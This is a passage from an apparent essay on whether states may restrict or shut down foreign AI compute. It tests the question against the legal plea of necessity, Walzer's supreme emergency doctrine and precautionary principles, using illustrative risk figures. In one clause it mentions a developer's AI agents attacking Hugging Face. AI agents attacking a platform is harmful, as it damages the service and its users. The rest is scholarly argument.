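The "only way" condition in Article 25 is not met if states can negotiate a solution before it is too late. The Commission counts cooperation with other states and international organisations among the possible ways, so a supplier state that never offered to negotiate would start with a weak case. A supplier state could also try the milder controls that Sastry and colleagues list, or stricter rules for its own companies, instead of a standing licence regime. These may be slower or more expensive, but under Article 25 extra cost does not justify breaking the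 obligation.

The more sensible reading of "only way" is that no other lawful measure would have averted the peril. If we took the phrase literally, hardly any plea could succeed, because a government can almost always do something else. Argentina, for example, could have chosen a different economic policy. Britain met the more sensible standard in the *Torrey Canyon* case, and a supplier state might meet it by switching off the one data centre that holds a stolen model. But if the thieves have already copied the model elsewhere, switching off the data centre would not avert the peril and so would not meet the standard. And if a few machines in the data centre hold all the copies, the plea would not cover shutting down the whole building.

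### What the affected states would lose

Article 25 also requires that the breach not seriously impair an essential interest of the other states. The Commission's commentary suggests a comparison, in which the interest the state protects must outweigh all the others on a reasonable assessment, not just from that state's own point of view. We could also read the condition as a fixed limit that forbids such damage whatever the breach prevents. The Court did not have to apply this condition to Hungary, because the plea had already failed.

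If a country runs its hospitals and tax offices on rented American chips, shutting down the chips for several weeks would seriously impair its essential interests. Reading the rule as a fixed limit would rule out the plea of necessity even if the shutdown saved millions of lives elsewhere, whereas reading it as a comparison might allow the plea.

Defenders can add that an AI catastrophe would also hit the affected state, so preventing it serves that state's own essential interests. This argument is strong if the shutdown would prevent the catastrophe. It is much weaker if the supplier's own companies keep training equally dangerous models, because the affected state then loses its computing power and remains in danger. A supplier state that imposed the same limits at home would have a much better case.

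### States that helped to create the danger

The rule that a state cannot invoke necessity if it contributed to the situation is probably the biggest obstacle for the United States, because many of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are based there, including the one whose agents attacked Hugging Face.

The US government does not run these companies, and a state is not automatically responsible for everything private firms do. But the question under Article 25 is whether the state contributed to the situation, and omissions count. Washington has the power to regulate these companies, but the Trump administration revoked the previous administration's 2023 order on AI, as Druzin and colleagues recount. In 2024 the governor of California vetoed a bill that addressed catastrophic harms from AI models. Washington also promotes the spread of American AI technology, which makes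 it hard to call its contribution merely incidental.

Someone could object that a failure to act counts as a contribution only if the state had a duty to act. Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, based on the right to life and the precautionary principle. If they are right, a state that lets its companies race ahead is breaching that duty before it claims necessity. Their argument is new and other lawyers may reject it, but the contribution bar does not depend on it. A government that knows about a danger and leaves its own companies free to increase it has contributed to it in any ordinary sense of the word.

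The bar affects some supplier states more than others. The Netherlands makes the lithography machines but is not home to the leading AI developers, so its contribution to the danger is smaller. The danger might also come from a developer in a third country that trained a model on smuggled chips. Even the United States could then argue that its contribution was incidental.

The best reply, however, is that people in danger should not be denied rescue because their rescuer was at fault. Suppose a man carelessly starts a fire in his flat, and the only way to warn the family next door is to break down their door. He should still do it, even though the fire was his fault. Similarly, if the United States can stop a catastrophe that would kill people in Indonesia, its past negligence is no reason to let them die.

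I think this reply is right about what the man should do. But he still has to pay for the door, and he is responsible for the fire. The contribution bar works in a similar way. Even if the rescue was right, the state remains responsible for the breach, and so has to end it and make full reparation. A supplier state in this position could shut down the data centre, admit that it had broken an obligation and pay for the damage, but it could not claim that it had committed no wrong.

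The Commission was more forgiving about distress, the plea available, for example, to a pilot who lands without permission to save the passengers. It recognised that a state in distress has often contributed to the situation, and it gave priority to saving lives. It deliberately set a stricter bar for necessity to keep that plea narrow. That seems sensible here, because a strict bar gives governments a reason to regulate their own companies before an emergency rather than restrict other countries during one.

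### The lesser evil

Under the moral argument from lesser evil, which does not depend on any treaty, we may do something normally wrong when every option does harm and the act prevents a much greater harm. If a child is drowning and the only boat nearby belongs to a stranger, you may take the boat without asking, but you should then return it and pay for any damage.

"Much greater" matters because the boat's owner has rights. Few people think we may harm one innocent person whenever this makes the overall outcome slightly better. We also have to compare the harmful act with the best alternative, not just with doing nothing.

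Suppose thieves are running a stolen model in a foreign data centre, and there is a 1% chance that they will use it to kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is 10,000. Switching off the data centre would remove the risk, but 20 hospital patients would die, which is far fewer than the expected deaths if nothing were done. Now suppose the host government could isolate the thieves' machines within a day, without harming any patients, and that this would remove all but a thousandth of the risk. The expected number of deaths would then be 10, so asking the host government to act would be better than the shutdown.

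A supplier state would normally make these estimates itself, and the moral argument provides no court to check them. The argument also doesn't strictly bar a state that contributed to the danger from relying on it. Someone who caused the danger still ought to choose the lesser evil, and may have a stronger duty to do so than a bystander, but they are to blame for leaving only bad options.

Philosophers distinguish a justification from an excuse. If an act is justified, it was the right thing to do in the circumstances. If it is merely excused, it was wrong, but the person does not deserve full blame, perhaps because she acted under threat or made a reasonable mistake. Taking the boat to rescue someone is justified, but if the person turns out to be a floating mannequin, many philosophers would say you are only excused.

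Whether necessity justifies a shutdown or merely excuses it affects what other states may do. If the shutdown is justified, the host state should not try to undo it while the danger lasts, and other states may help keep the machines off. If it is merely excused, the host may try to restart its machines, and other states should not help to keep them off. The International Law Commission does not settle the question, and writes of a "justification or excuse" for not performing the obligation. Either way, the plea concerns one state's breach and gives that state no general authority over the other.

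### Why necessity ends with the peril

Necessity does not cancel the obligation. The Court held that a treaty may be dormant during a state of necessity, but that the duty to comply revives as soon as the necessity ends. A supplier state that switched off a data centre to stop a stolen model would have to let the centre's owner switch it back on once the copies of the model were gone.

The LG&E tribunal applied this idea to Argentina, which had extended its Emergency Law several times and still had it in force when the tribunal decided the case. The tribunal distinguished the legal emergency from the actual one, which it held had ended with the election of President Kirchner in April 2003. It also observed that since 1901 Argentina had spent more time in periods of emergency than outside them.

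A state that successfully pleads necessity may still have to pay compensation. The CMS tribunal held that necessity can remove the wrongfulness of an act without removing the duty to compensate the owner of the right that the state sacrificed. Otherwise, it reasoned, one side would bear the whole cost of protecting the other's essential interests. The LG&E tribunal again disagreed, and awarded no damages for the period of necessity. The CMS view seems fairer for AI compute, because if shutting down a foreign data centre protects the whole world, its owner should not have to pay for that protection alone.

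A supplier state has no power to make laws for Indonesia or Brazil, and a plea of necessity cannot create one, because it only excuses a breach. A defender of a licensing regime could cite LG&E, where the tribunal excused a piece of legislation, Argentina's Emergency Law. But Argentina already had the power to make its own laws, and necessity only protected it from liability to foreign investors when it used that power.

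Agreements have often followed unilateral acts. When Russia banned seal hunting in 1893, it called the measure provisional and offered to negotiate a longer-term settlement. After Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, states concluded a convention on intervening at sea against oil pollution. In 1995 Canada seized a Spanish fishing ship on the high seas, saying this was necessary to stop overfishing. Within weeks it agreed with the European Community to release the ship and to stop applying its rules to Spanish and Portuguese vessels in the area.

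## Supreme emergency: overriding rights when a community may be destroyed

Under Article 25, a state cannot plead necessity for breaking certain rules of war. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer (1977) argues that a community may break one of the most important of these rules and deliberately kill civilians if it faces destruction and nothing else can save it. He calls this a "supreme emergency," a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. If he is right, the case for controlling chips can look easy, because refusing someone a chip is much milder than killing them.

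### Walzer's two conditions

Walzer thinks that armies may not deliberately attack civilians to win a war sooner, or even to save lives overall. He makes an exception only when a danger is imminent, unusual and horrifying. The exception does not cover a country that is about to lose a province, because that danger is ordinary, or a country that might be wiped out one day, because that danger is not imminent.

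Nazism is Michael Walzer's model of a horrifying danger. In a later essay, "Emergency Ethics", he says that a supreme emergency threatens a community's survival and its deepest values. He has in mind both the deaths of its members and the end of a way of life that they inherited from their ancestors and would pass on to their children.

Walzer thinks, with some hesitation, that the exception also covers a threat to a single nation. This is puzzling, because he does not think a person may kill a bystander to save her own life. He doubts that the number of lives at stake explains the difference, since large nations would then have more right to kill than small ones. His best answer is that we can live in a world where people are sometimes murdered, but a world where whole peoples are enslaved or massacred would be unbearable.

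### The bombing of German cities

Walzer's main case is the British bombing of German cities. In November 1940, after a German raid on Coventry, the Royal Air Force told its crews to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 it was telling them to aim at residential areas, not docks or aircraft factories, and they could hit little else. A 1941 study found that only about two in nine of the planes sent out dropped their bombs within five miles of the target. Over the war the policy killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians.

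Walzer defends the early raids because a German victory seemed close and Britain had no other way to attack Germany. He describes the decision as wagering a certain crime against an immeasurable evil. A leader cannot know that the crime will work, but she must first study the case, take the best advice and look for alternatives.

On his account the emergency lasted from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. In July 1942 Churchill said that Russia's resistance and America's entry into the war had opened other ways to win. The raids went on until the spring of 1945, so most of the victims died after the justification had ended.

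Walzer thinks that even during those two years, Britain overrode the victims' rights without cancelling them. He accepts the paradox that the leader who gives the order does what she ought to do and is also guilty of a crime. The distinction matters in practice because a leader who knows that her victims still have their rights has a reason to stop bombing at the first opportunity, even if it is still useful.

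Walzer does not extend the defence to Hiroshima. American officials argued that the atomic bomb killed fewer people than an invasion and more firebombing would have. Walzer answers that the United States was itself threatening the invasion and firebombing because it insisted on unconditional surrender, and that it owed the Japanese an attempt at negotiation first. A government cannot cite a danger as a supreme emergency if it can end that danger by changing its own policy. This is a serious problem for a supplier state whose own companies are racing to build dangerous systems.

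### Norway and the rights of bystanders

The affected states are more like neutral Norway in 1940 than like Germany. Churchill first used the phrase "supreme emergency" for a plan to mine Norway's waters to stop shipments of iron ore to Germany. He argued that Britain was defending the small countries of Europe, so they should not hold it back by insisting on their legal rights. Someone could make the same argument today for supplier states that claim to protect everyone from AI.

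Walzer rejects this argument. The Norwegians had done nothing to lose their rights, and the justice of Britain's cause could not take those rights away. A neutral state may fail to see a threat, or act selfishly, but it is still entitled to judge for itself whether to join the fight.

A real supreme emergency could still have allowed Britain to override Norway's rights, but Walzer thinks there was none in April 1940. Britain acted "at the first minute rather than the last", he writes. The Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, and the British were hoping for a quick victory, not trying to avoid defeat.

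The mining also went badly. Britain laid the mines on 8 April, and Germany, which had learned of the plans, invaded the next day. It occupied Norway for the rest of the war and kept receiving the ore. The British and Hitler both sincerely believed that losing the ore would cripple Germany, but they seem to have greatly overestimated the effect. Governments could likewise overestimate the effect of cutting off a rival's chips.

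### Whether a leader is justified or only excused

The philosopher Brian Orend thinks that it makes no sense to say that someone ought to do wrong. In his view a supreme emergency is a moral tragedy. A leader who bombs civilians commits murder, and a leader who refuses fails to protect her own people, so whatever she does is wrong. But a threatened country will fight to survive whatever morality requires, so Orend offers it rules of prudence. It should

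- use extreme measures only as a last resort,
- declare publicly what it is going to do,
- ask the international community for help,
- aim only at survival, and
- act only if it has a reasonable chance of success.

The killing remains wrong, but we may excuse it. Orend compares the country to a man who is about to be murdered and, in terror, pulls a stranger in front of him.

Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, replies that governments do not make decisions the way that man does. Churchill and his colleagues discussed the bombing in committees and had time to weigh the arguments. The excuse fits the control of AI compute even less well, because an agency that publishes a rule on chips and takes comments for sixty days is not acting on animal instinct.

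Orend's rules are also hard to defend on grounds of prudence alone. A country that wants only to survive may do better to keep its plans secret, and it has reason to try its last hope even if the chance of success is tiny. The rules make more sense as moral rules. A supplier state that switched off foreign data centres without warning, and without first asking for help, would break at least two of them.

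### Who can invoke the doctrine, and for what

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady asks why only states should have this exemption from the ban on attacking civilians. Some rebel movements also speak for a threatened people, large companies are central to many people's lives, and an individual may be in desperate danger too. If all of them could invoke supreme emergency, an exemption meant to be extremely rare would become common. Coady concludes that the ban is absolute.

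Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, asks whether our enemies could also use the doctrine, and whether it requires a danger to a whole civilisation or only to one society. He reads Walzer as thinking aloud about what happens when the stakes are too high for the ordinary restraints on fighting to remain viable, not as proposing a change to the laws of war. On this reading, a government could not write supreme emergency into its export regulations, because the doctrine describes rules breaking down and does not supply new ones.

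Another critic, Stephen Nathanson, thinks Walzer's description of the danger is too loose, because almost anyone in a frightening situation believes that everything decent is under threat. Many Americans believed this after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the attackers probably saw the United States as such a threat.

Primoratz agrees that the threshold is too vague, but he wants to raise it rather than abolish the exception. He allows deliberate attacks on civilians only to prevent a "moral disaster", meaning the extermination of a people or its violent expulsion from its land. Losing political independence is not enough. He also rejects Walzer's wager because it gambles with innocent people's lives. He requires very strong reasons to believe that the attack will work and that nothing else will. He does not think the British bombing ever met this standard.

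Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, argues that critics overlook how tightly Walzer confines the exception, and that the exception follows from the value he places on political community. *‘Supreme Emergencies’, ontological holism, and rights to communal membership* answers the complaint that Walzer puts communities above people by arguing that protecting a community is a way of protecting its members. Communities shape who their members are, so each member has a strong interest in living in one that governs itself.

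That defence supports the affected states at least as much as the supplier states. If people have such a strong interest in a self-governing community, a foreign power that controls the computers their government runs on damages something of great value, though losing control of computers is much less serious than losing a country.

An AI catastrophe that killed most people would meet even Primoratz's definition of a moral disaster. His demand for evidence is much harder to meet. A supplier state would need very strong reasons to think that its controls would prevent the catastrophe, but smuggling and more efficient algorithms are both reasons to doubt that they would.

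### Threats without an aggressor

People usually apply the supreme emergency doctrine to a threat that an enemy creates on purpose, such as Hitler's plan to conquer Europe, and they direct the extreme measures at members of the enemy's community. An AI accident, however, might happen without anyone wanting it. In 2008 the philosopher Per Sandin asked whether the doctrine also covers unintended threats, such as plagues and asteroids.

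Sandin imagines that a deadly flu virus is about to spread from the farms of poor farmers who live close to their pigs and ducks. The farmers know nothing about it, and there is no time to explain. We can save our own community only by isolating them or forcing them to take drugs that sometimes kill. He concludes that a version of Walzer's doctrine seems to apply, since a plague can destroy a community as thoroughly as an army can.

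But Sandin doubts that the doctrine is defensible. Communities have often disappeared or changed beyond recognition without morality ending. The doctrine can also permit terrible trade-offs. Suppose a community of one million people can save itself only by doing something that kills ten million people, spread so thinly across the world that no other community is in danger. If the survival of communities matters most, the small community may go ahead. He thinks this counts against the doctrine, and it should worry affected states, which could suffer this kind of scattered harm.

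Walzer forbids measures that would cause an even worse disaster. Sandin replies that people in a crisis are badly placed to predict what their measures will cause. His example is the scientists who built the atomic bomb, who had to calculate whether it might set off a chain reaction in the whole atmosphere. They concluded that it would not, but they could have been wrong. A government that disabled a rival's data centres would likewise have to judge whether doing so would start a war.

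An AI accident is quite similar to the flu. If a data centre in an affected state is running a stolen, dangerous model, the state is like the farmers, because it is the source of the threat even if it is blameless. But most affected states only want to buy or rent chips, so they are more like a distant village that keeps no ducks. Even someone who accepts harsh measures against the farmers needs a separate argument for imposing them on the village.

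### From killing to withholding chips

Defenders of compute control can grant many of these doubts and still argue from the greater to the lesser.

1. In a supreme emergency, a state may kill innocent people to save its community.
2. The danger of an AI catastrophe is a supreme emergency.
3. Withholding chips from people wrongs them much less than killing them.
4. If a danger justifies a grave wrong, it also justifies any lesser wrong that would avert it equally well.
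5. Therefore a supplier state may withhold chips to avert an AI catastrophe.

Premise 4 is plausible for a single act. If you may break down a door to reach a child in a fire, you may certainly pick the lock, as long as that is just as quick. The defender doesn't need premise 1, because someone like Coady, who thinks we may never kill civilians, can still allow milder wrongs in extreme situations.

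Walzer himself gives the argument some support. In a 2006 preface, he thinks that the embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones that contained Iraq between 1991 and 2003 worked, and that measures like these are much easier to justify than a war. But he defends their use against a brutal regime that had already attacked its neighbours and massacred its own people, and most states affected by compute control have done nothing of the kind. He also thinks a group of nations must share the work. Because the United States ended up doing nearly all of it, it could also abandon containment and invade.

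Premise 2 is the weakest. As with the necessity argument, the evidence so far supports at most short emergencies, such as the days before a stolen model spreads. Even if all the premises are true, they do not justify a regime of compute control, for three reasons.

A control regime would last longer than the two years of Walzer's emergency, so its small harms would add up. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a shortage of chips slows medical care and causes one extra death a year for every 100,000 people in countries with two billion inhabitants. That is 20,000 deaths a year, or 300,000 after fifteen years, about as many as the bombing of Germany killed. A mild measure can therefore become a grave wrong if it continues long enough. Defenders of the regime have to weigh all the harm it does over time against the danger, and do so again whenever the danger changes.

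The best reply comes from Walzer's chapter on nuclear weapons. He thinks that threatening to kill millions of civilians is immoral but that states may make the threat for now because it prevents nuclear war. He writes that nuclear weapons have made supreme emergency a permanent condition. By the same reasoning, perhaps a permanent regime of chip control is acceptable too. But Walzer also says that such a position is never stable and that governments must look for ways out of it, even at some risk. He thinks people tolerate deterrence partly because it leaves them free to live normal lives, and he doubts that anyone would accept it for long if it required governments to keep millions of people under restraint. Chip control restrains people every day, though much less harshly than captivity.

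The argument also treats ruling people as a small amount of harm. A surgeon may amputate an unconscious patient's leg to save his life, but she may not then choose what he eats for the next ten years, even though a dull diet is far less harmful than losing a leg. Taking over someone's decisions is a different kind of wrong from injuring him, so we can't show that it is permissible by pointing to a worse injury that is. A defender might fairly compare such control to quarantine, which restricts healthy people for the sake of others. But people in quarantine usually live under the government that orders it and can vote against it, and the order ends when they are no longer a danger.

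Walzer imagines one defender and one aggressor, but several governments supply AI chips, and China is building an industry of its own. If the danger justifies control by one government, it may justify control by each of them, including over one another.

### Two blocs that both claim an emergency

Suppose two rival blocs, North and South, are each about to train a very powerful AI system. Each training run has a 5% chance of an accident that would kill everyone, and the two risks are independent. If both runs go ahead, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Each bloc can remotely shut down the other's data centres, but doing so would kill 1,000 hospital patients.

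North reasons that shutting down South would lower the risk from 9.75% to 5%. In a world of eight billion people, that means 380 million fewer expected deaths, with the loss of 1,000 lives. On these figures the wager looks overwhelmingly good. But South can make the same calculation about North with equally accurate figures.

Walzer's case differs from the accident case because it has an aggressor. Nazi leaders could also have said that their nation was in mortal danger, but anyone could have answered that they had started the war and could end it. Letting enemies use the doctrine is less troubling when only one side's claim is true. In the accident case, both claims are true because each bloc endangers the other.

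North could also lower the risk to 5% by cancelling its own run. That would reduce the risk as much as shutting down South, and no patients would die. The shutdown is therefore not North's only option, and North's claim fails for the same reason as the American argument about Hiroshima. The same is true of South. If both cancel their runs, the risk falls to zero.

North will probably object that cancelling would leave South with the only powerful system, and that South would then dominate North. This fear may be reasonable, but it is no longer about an accident. On Primoratz's view, preventing extermination would justify killing innocent people, but preventing the loss of independence to a rival would not. Walzer is more permissive because he counts the freedom of a political community among the highest values, so on his view North might have a claim if South were likely to enslave its people.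 But South could sincerely believe the same about North, and the doctrine provides no judge to decide between them.

If each bloc also believes that the other may strike first, both have less time to decide. Nuclear deterrence eased this pressure because both sides had many weapons that would survive an attack, so neither gained much by striking first. A remote switch could increase it, because the bloc that used it first might disable the computers the other needed to respond.

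Suppose a third country rents chips from both blocs. North orders it to stop serving South's companies, South orders it to stop serving North's, and each threatens to switch off the chips it supplies if the country disobeys. Norway was in a similar position in 1940, caught between British mines and a German invasion. If a supreme emergency gave a bloc a right to obedience, this country would have a duty to obey two orders that could leave it with no chips, whichever bloc it served. The doctrine can at most permit each bloc to act against the country.

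## Precaution: acting against a catastrophe whose probability is unknown

A plea of necessity fails if the state can show only that a peril is possible, and Primoratz would override civilians' rights only for very strong reasons. Supplier states don't have evidence about AI in general that meets either standard. Precautionary principles let governments act before the probability of a harm is known, so they may look like the best argument for a state that wants to control AI compute now.

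### Harm, knowledge and remedy

Most precautionary principles have three parts. The harm condition sets how bad the possible damage must be, the knowledge condition sets how much evidence of it is needed, and the remedy is what governments should do when a danger meets both conditions.

The best-known example is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Its harm condition is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage". Its knowledge condition is easy to meet, because states may act without "full scientific certainty". Its remedy is "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

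Principle 15 is about the environment, so a supplier state could use it only as a model, and even then it would not help much. It rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but a government may still hold back because a measure would be ineffective, too expensive or unjust. It also gives no state authority over another.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares the Rio text with a stronger version, the Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote in 1998. The statement calls for precautions even if the science has not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. Defenders of compute control might like this, because developers would have to show that their systems are safe. But the statement also requires an open and democratic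 process that includes the parties who might be affected, so a supplier state that cited it while imposing control without the affected states would be violating it.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a core precautionary principle, which uses a decision rule called maximin. Under maximin you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist, so you choose B.

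Sunstein (2024) points out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that option A might be better if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million. Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to cases that meet four conditions. He adapts the first three from the political philosopher John Rawls.

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
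3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

AI risk plausibly meets the first condition, since experts disagree so much about the probability of a catastrophe. It probably meets the third and fourth as well. The second is much harder to meet because, as Sunstein notes, eliminating the worst outcomes of AI would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

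The second condition is also easy to abuse when control is unrepresentative, because the decision-makers are not the people who would lose the gains. An official in Washington may care very little whether a hospital in Brazil gets better diagnostic software. The condition makes sense only if we apply it to the people who would go without those gains.

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes Gardiner's conditions a little differently. He says the precaution must be sure to prevent the catastrophe and must require very little sacrifice. Compute control is not sure to prevent an AI catastrophe, because of smuggling and more efficient algorithms. The worst outcome with control is therefore that people put up with it and the catastrophe happens anyway.

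Maximin can rule out a precaution that might fail. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm the animals that drink the water. The lake might also recover without help, or die whatever we do. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst outcome of adding iron acetate is −17, and the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12. Under maximin, we should therefore do nothing.

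Under a rival rule, minimax regret, we choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. If we add iron acetate and it turns out to be useless, we are 5 worse off than we could have been. If we do nothing and it would have worked, we are 7 worse off, so the rule favors adding it.

Strictly applied to AI compute, maximin could favour no control, because a catastrophe after years of control is slightly worse than a catastrophe without it. It would be absurd to let such a small difference decide the matter. But a defender of control who gives up maximin for this reason needs another rule, and most alternatives require some idea of how probable the outcomes are or how much they matter.

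Steel also thinks that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Everyone agrees that we should take a precaution that is sure to prevent a disaster and requires almost no sacrifice. Such cases don't show what to do when the precaution requires a large sacrifice or might fail.

### Sunstein's objection and his own principle

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because it forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between, each of which creates some risk to health or the environment. For AI compute, a government that does not restrict chips risks a catastrophe, while one that restricts them may slow medical research or help an authoritarian government. If any serious risk is enough to forbid a policy, the principle forbids both policies.

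In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein defends precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophic outcomes are possible. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the burdens come now and the benefits come much later, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

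In a later essay, Sunstein asks how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what we lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, the options offer similar gains, and avoiding the worst case does not mean giving up too much. He also thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. He includes AI among his examples.

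This supports strong measures against AI risk, but it does not show who should take them. Sunstein is mostly thinking of regulators who answer to the public they protect. If they take too many precautions, that public suffers from the mistake and can elect someone else. People in a state affected by compute controls would be harmed by the supplier's mistakes but could not vote out the supplier's government.

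Earlier writers used genetically modified crops and nuclear power as examples of technologies that called for maximin, but Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

For irreversible harms, Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends buying an "option", which means giving something up now to be able to prevent the harm later. A registry of chips could be such an option, because governments would know where the chips are without restricting anyone's use of them. A remote switch would also be an option, but only for whoever holds it, and it would create a new danger for everyone else.

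### When the remedy carries its own catastrophe

Steel defends the precautionary principle against the charge of incoherence. Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, reports that Steel favours a version under which we should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if a scientifically plausible mechanism could lead from it to a catastrophe.

Manson's review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* summarises two tests that Steel adds. Consistency requires that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass. Steel's example of a precaution that passes the first test is climate policy. Climate change could severely harm many millions of people, whereas an effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1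 to 3.5% by 2050, which is expensive but not a catastrophe.

Control of AI compute by a few states is harder to justify under Steel's principle. Sastry and colleagues, who broadly favour governing compute, list the concentration of power among its risks. A government that decides who may have chips could reserve the most capable AI for itself and use it for surveillance and war. It could then deny rivals the computing power they would need to resist, so the abuse might become permanent. This is a plausible mechanism for catastrophe. If we should restrict AI development under Steel's principle, we should also restrict the regime that would enforce those restrictions.

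In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the most dangerous AI development. They admit that their plan creates some pathways to authoritarian rule, but they think the current trajectory is riskier.

A defender of the precautionary principle could try to exclude the abuse of power by requiring more evidence of a harm before the principle applies. Steel explains that such a threshold does not solve the problem in general, because the contradiction returns if the harm from the precaution also meets it. A stricter standard of evidence would probably exclude the AI catastrophe first, since governments have abused power many times but nobody has yet lost control of a superintelligent machine.

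Another reply is that a precaution is always against some particular danger. Sandin points out that a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is taking a precaution against infection, not against the spread of resistant bacteria. A supplier state could similarly say that its chip regime is a precaution against AI catastrophe and that abuse is a separate matter. Steel answers that we have no good reason to ignore a plausible and significant harm just because we were thinking about a different one.

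Some philosophers rely instead on the idea that our duty not to cause harm is stronger than our duty to prevent it. Steel thinks this usually works against regulation, because a government causes whatever harm its regulations do. This is a particular problem for a supplier state. If it abuses its control, it harms the affected states itself, whereas if it leaves them alone, it mostly just fails to prevent harms that others would cause.

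The defender's best reply is that doing nothing may also lead to permanent abuse of power, because a dictator or a company might be the first to build an extremely powerful AI system and use it to rule everyone else. If control lowers the total risk of abuse, as Scher and colleagues believe their plan would, it no longer fails the test. But to know whether it does, we have to compare probabilities, which precautionary principles were supposed to let us avoid.

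### Three options compared

Steel and the philosopher Paul Bartha have proposed a version of the principle that makes this comparison. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, explains that under this version we should choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and consider ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties.

Suppose a government has three options. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. The middle column counts only the risk of irreversible abuse that the control itself adds.

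| Option | AI catastrophe | Irreversible abuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Control imposed by a few states | 3% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Control by consent, which starts later | 3.5% | 0.3% | 3.8% |

(Adding the two risks assumes that they can't both happen. If they were independent, the totals for the two kinds of control would be about 4.46% and 3.79%, which makes no difference to the order.)

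Imposed control is better than no control but worse than control by consent. A supplier state that compared imposed control only with doing nothing would wrongly conclude that the precautionary principle required it to impose control. The Wingspread statement guards against this mistake by requiring an examination of the full range of alternatives.

Delay is the main drawback of asking for consent. In the example, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 3.5% under the consented regime and 3% under the imposed one. Longer negotiations would raise the 3.5%. If it reached 4.2%, the consented regime's total would be 4.5%, the same as for imposed control. Imposed control would therefore be better only if the extra risk from waiting grew from 0.5 percentage points to more than 1.2.

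How long a delay would make imposed control the better choice depends on when the danger comes. If the 5% is spread evenly over ten years, and either regime removes two-fifths of the remaining risk once it starts, each year of delay adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk. The consented regime in the table starts two and a half years late, and it would have to start more than six years late before imposed control became the better choice. If the whole 5% falls in the next three years, each year of delay adds about 0.67 points, and imposed control becomes the better choice after a delay of only 1.8 years. So someone who thinks the danger is very close has a much better argument for acting without consent, provided negotiations would take that long.

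### When nobody knows the figures

Nobody knows the real numbers, but we don't need all of them to compare the options. Imposed control is better only if waiting for consent adds more risk than consent avoids by preventing abuse. In the example, consent avoids 1.2 points of risk and the delay adds 0.5, so consent is better.

Ranges are sometimes enough to make a decision, a kind of reasoning Sunstein calls breakeven analysis. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it without knowing where in that range the benefits fall. Likewise, if consent avoids between 0.5 and 3 points of risk and delay adds between 0.1 and 0.4, consent is better anywhere in those ranges. If delay might add as much as 2 points, the ranges overlap and can't show which option is better.

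The original level of danger also matters. Suppose, again for illustration, that imposed control always removes 40% of the risk of an AI catastrophe, that consented control removes 30%, and that the risks of abuse stay at 1.5% and 0.3%. Then

- if the danger is below 1%, no control is best;
- if it is between 1% and 12%, consented control is best; and
- if it is above 12%, imposed control is best.

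On these assumptions, imposed control is worse than doing nothing if the danger is below 3.75%. At around 10%, an estimate that Scher and colleagues say is common, consent is slightly better than imposed control. At 20%, imposed control is better, with a total risk of 13.5% against 14.3% for consent. However, a government that believed the danger was 20% would probably also claim more sweeping powers, which would raise the risk of abuse.

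Sunstein calls it arbitrary to treat every possibility as equally likely when we know nothing about the probabilities, because ignorance gives us no reason to think they are equal. The result would also depend on how we listed the possibilities. Someone who listed "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" would put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, while someone who listed three kinds of catastrophe and one kind of safety would put it at 75%.

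Sunstein also thinks that complete ignorance is rare, and that regulators can often give a range for a probability, such as 1% to 5%. If they can do this for AI catastrophe, they should try to do it for abuse too. A supplier state that publishes estimates only for catastrophe has not compared the two dangers.

### When the probabilities are tiny

Under Steel and Bartha's rule, any reduction in the probability of catastrophe outweighs any ordinary benefit. Stefánsson illustrates a problem with this rule using an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. A government is about to decide against a lockdown because its experts agree that the number of patients in intensive care would stay just below the level that counts as a catastrophe. Then the least trustworthy expert arrives late and says there would be one more patient, which is enough to reach that level. Because he might be right, no economic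 gain, however large, could now justify avoiding the lockdown.

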